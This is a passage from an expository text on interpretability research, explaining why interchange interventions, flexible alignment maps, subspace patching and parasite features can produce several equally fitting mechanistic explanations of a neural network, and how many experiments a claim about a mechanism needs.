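Swapping in a hidden unit's value from another input can show whether the output depends on h₁ − h₂ or on h₃ + h₄. For the input (1, 1), the correct output is 0. Replacing h₂ with its value for (0, 0), which is 0, changes the output to 1 if it depends on h₁ − h₂ and leaves it at 0 if it depends on h₃ + h₄. Replacing h₃ instead with its value for (1, 0), which is 1, leaves the output at 0 in the first case and changes it to 1 in the second. The output might also depend on the average of h₁ − h₂ and h₃ + h₄, in which case either swap would give 0.5, a result that neither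 method alone would produce.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Rotations are a small class of maps. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction, and proved that any algorithm for a task can match any network under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs in a sequence, even an endless one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
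- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The two-unit network for exclusive-or breaks the second assumption because two inputs produce the same state. Large networks are less likely to break it. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies it.

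If a network has a different state for every input, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the state. It can then assign each pair of base and source inputs a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The swaps succeed because the map contains the algorithm, even if the network does not. This is a mathematical version of the objection to Weiskopf that a sufficiently strange mapping could make any cognitive model true of any brain.

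The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. For the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm in which one variable records the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, the swaps reached 100 per cent accuracy. In the version with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model began to learn the task. So even the fifth assumption seems unnecessary in practice.

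Flexible maps also removed evidence about which layer holds a variable. A small network learned to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair was equal were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With flexible maps, these variables were almost equally easy to find in every layer.

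### Many explanations of one small network

The non-uniqueness that Sutter and colleagues found comes from powerful maps, but it can also occur with very simple ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them check every possible circuit. One had two middle layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or perfectly.

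Researchers looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate by dividing its activity into a range for "true" and a range for "false". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit has two binary inputs, a and b, and its activity is 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.25 it represents "a or b", and with a threshold of 0.75 it represents "a and b".

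Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that passed every swap. They tried only two algorithms for this network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. This is a more serious problem than the number of interpretations, because the mappings had to predict the effects of interventions.

As the middle layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

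Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it was sufficient by itself, whereas Wang and colleagues also asked whether the network fails without its circuit. Because one tiny network had 85 sufficient circuits, many of them would probably fail that second test. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it is unclear how far these counts apply to one. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

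### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction can also mislead, although many researchers had hoped to avoid these problems by using only rotations. Suppose that the activity of a block of units has two perpendicular directions. Activity along the first differs between two sentences, A and B, but has no effect on the rest of the network. Activity along the second could change the output, but is the same for both sentences. The activity is then, say, (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B.

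Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The strength along v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times v to B's activity gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the output by opening a route that is normally *dormant*. It raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1, whereas replacing all of B's activity with A's would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. The patch result alone would make v seem to carry the information that distinguishes the sentences.

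Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on GPT-2 small and found a direction in one block of ordinary units that seemed to record the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, although that block contributes very little to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also found a direction for the same information elsewhere in the model, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it. A search by patching can therefore find a direction whether or not the model uses it, so a successful search does not show that the model does.

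Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common inside blocks of ordinary units. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on what it writes. Activity along some of these dimensions is likely to differ between any two kinds of input. They think that patching the residual stream is safer.

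Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that reasonable and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. A genuine feature may lie along a direction that only partly affects later layers, because those layers do not respond to activity along exactly the same axis. Having a disconnected component therefore does not make a direction misleading. Wu and colleagues also attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its maps.

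The reply refutes a rule that would reject every direction with a disconnected component, but it doesn't make the direction (1, 1)/√2 a good explanation in the example, where the second coordinate normally carries no information about the sentences. In one sense, the two sides want different things from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defend the method partly because it lets people predict and control the model. A dormant route may be enough for control, but it doesn't explain what the model does when nobody intervenes.

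### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to directions that a network uses for other purposes. A *parasite feature* combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

The four-unit network for exclusive-or can have a parasite feature. Suppose its output depends only on h₁ − h₂, and an experimenter wants to show that the network uses "a without b", which is the value of h₃. A linear map can read a variable along one direction and write the new value along another, so the experimenter can take the difference between the source and the base in h₃ and add it to both h₃ and h₁. The output then agrees with the second method for every pair of inputs, even though it doesn't depend on h₃. Swapping h₃ alone would reveal the problem, because the output would not change. A rotation has less freedom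 to do this because it must read and write along the same direction, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features are possible with rotations too, under stricter assumptions.

One study began with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. It used rotations plus a linear map that could stretch and skew two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, swapping the supposed variable for gender strongly changed the relative probabilities of "is" and "are".

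The second case was the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, a variable that other researchers had suggested the model might plausibly use. Rotations alone had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved the activity to many points in the plane that the map had found. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. By contrast, for subject-verb number agreement, a genuine feature, inputs of each kind were already in the region that produced their own output.

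Removing the plane lowered Llama's accuracy at addition slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13. This is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane to add. However, the fall was slightly larger than for most random planes, and the researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated.

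The carry case is less clear than the gender case, because a carry does change the tens digit, whereas gender has nothing to do with the number of an English verb. The conclusion about the carry therefore depends on the geometry and the ablation, and the paper defines independence between two directions only informally. But the researchers also used the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

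### Choosing between maps that fit

One reply to these results is to restrict the map, since a simple map is less able to compute the answer itself. This had some success in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments. As the Pythia model learned the indirect-object task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most flexible maps were accurate throughout. But the restriction is hard to justify. Some features may not lie in a linear subspace, so a researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed part of the answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that they find the linear results intuitively more convincing, but cannot justify this formally. Even if the restriction were justified, parasite features show that it would not be enough to establish that a mapping is right.

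Another check is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. The flexible maps for the indirect-object task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names. This is a good way to catch a map that has memorised its examples, but it is less useful against parasite features, which pass tests on new examples of the same kind. To detect those, an experimenter needs a test on which the proposed feature and the parasite differ, such as removing the subspace or patching its directions separately.

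A function that many models share is less likely to be an accident of one search. To find such functions, Trott suggests looking for ones that are useful for predicting text and that researchers can define in terms of the words and pieces of words the model receives. Induction heads are a good candidate because they track earlier sequences and have appeared in models of many sizes. But a mapping that doesn't generalise to other models may still be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which small changes to training led networks to learn different algorithms for the same arithmetic task.

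Preferring simpler explanations might also help, but researchers have to define simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. The strongest kind must have the fewest possible parts, while a circuit can meet the weaker definitions even if a completely different one is smaller. More than one circuit can meet even the strongest definition, as when a network has two identical copies of a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues add that one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one. They prefer to require that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out or pass several kinds of test.

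### When several descriptions are true

A final option is to accept more than one mapping. Physicists describe the same motion with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to ask whether a unique explanation is achievable.

Several descriptions of the information in a layer can be true at once. The wider network for exclusive-or contains all four variables, whichever of them its output uses. A description of what the network uses must also match what its output depends on. If the output depends only on h₁ − h₂, the description in terms of h₃ + h₄ is a false account of how the network reaches its answer. If the output depends on both quantities, a complete account must include both.

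Circuits with different parts may also carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses work in which researchers kept a task fixed, varied the statistics of the inputs, and found this pattern, which they called "phantom specialisation". *Explanation Multiplicity* instead varied seven choices in the analysis and tested the resulting circuits, which were not interchangeable in function. A list of parts isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers have to compare what the circuits do.

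*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require the circuit or the alignment map to be unique, and compares circuits through simplified representations of them. This makes the comparison easier, but two circuits with matching simplified representations might still differ in details that matter for some other purpose.

### How many experiments a claim needs

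He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, took a different approach and asked which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. Their answer depends on D, the average amount of information that each trial provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If α is the acceptable probability of error, the average number of trials must be at least

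ln(1/α) / D

With α at 0.05 and D at 0.1, this is about 30 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. D is zero when the experimenter can only set the four-unit network's inputs and observe its output, because both methods always give the same answer. Letting the experimenter swap h₂ makes D greater than zero.

He et al. applied this to the smallest set of parts that carries a task's answer, measured by how often swapping those parts changes the output as predicted. Thirty recurrent networks all had perfect accuracy on a task, but the smallest set had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. In the indirect-object task, the smallest set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same design but different random starts. Wang et al.'s circuit for this task is much larger because it also includes the heads that work out the answer.

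The result also depends on how often a swap must succeed. With a stricter threshold, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. Claims close to the threshold take many trials to test, because halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number needed.

He and colleagues tested 223 preregistered claims about circuits in seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, and confirmed 220. Most tests took about as many trials as the researchers had predicted. This shows that some claims about mechanisms can be established with known error rates, even though explanations in general are not unique. For example, a claim that some set of at most three heads can carry the answer is true even if several sets can. But it is much weaker than a claim about which algorithm the model uses, which the method can confirm only if the available experiments distinguish it from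 every alternative.
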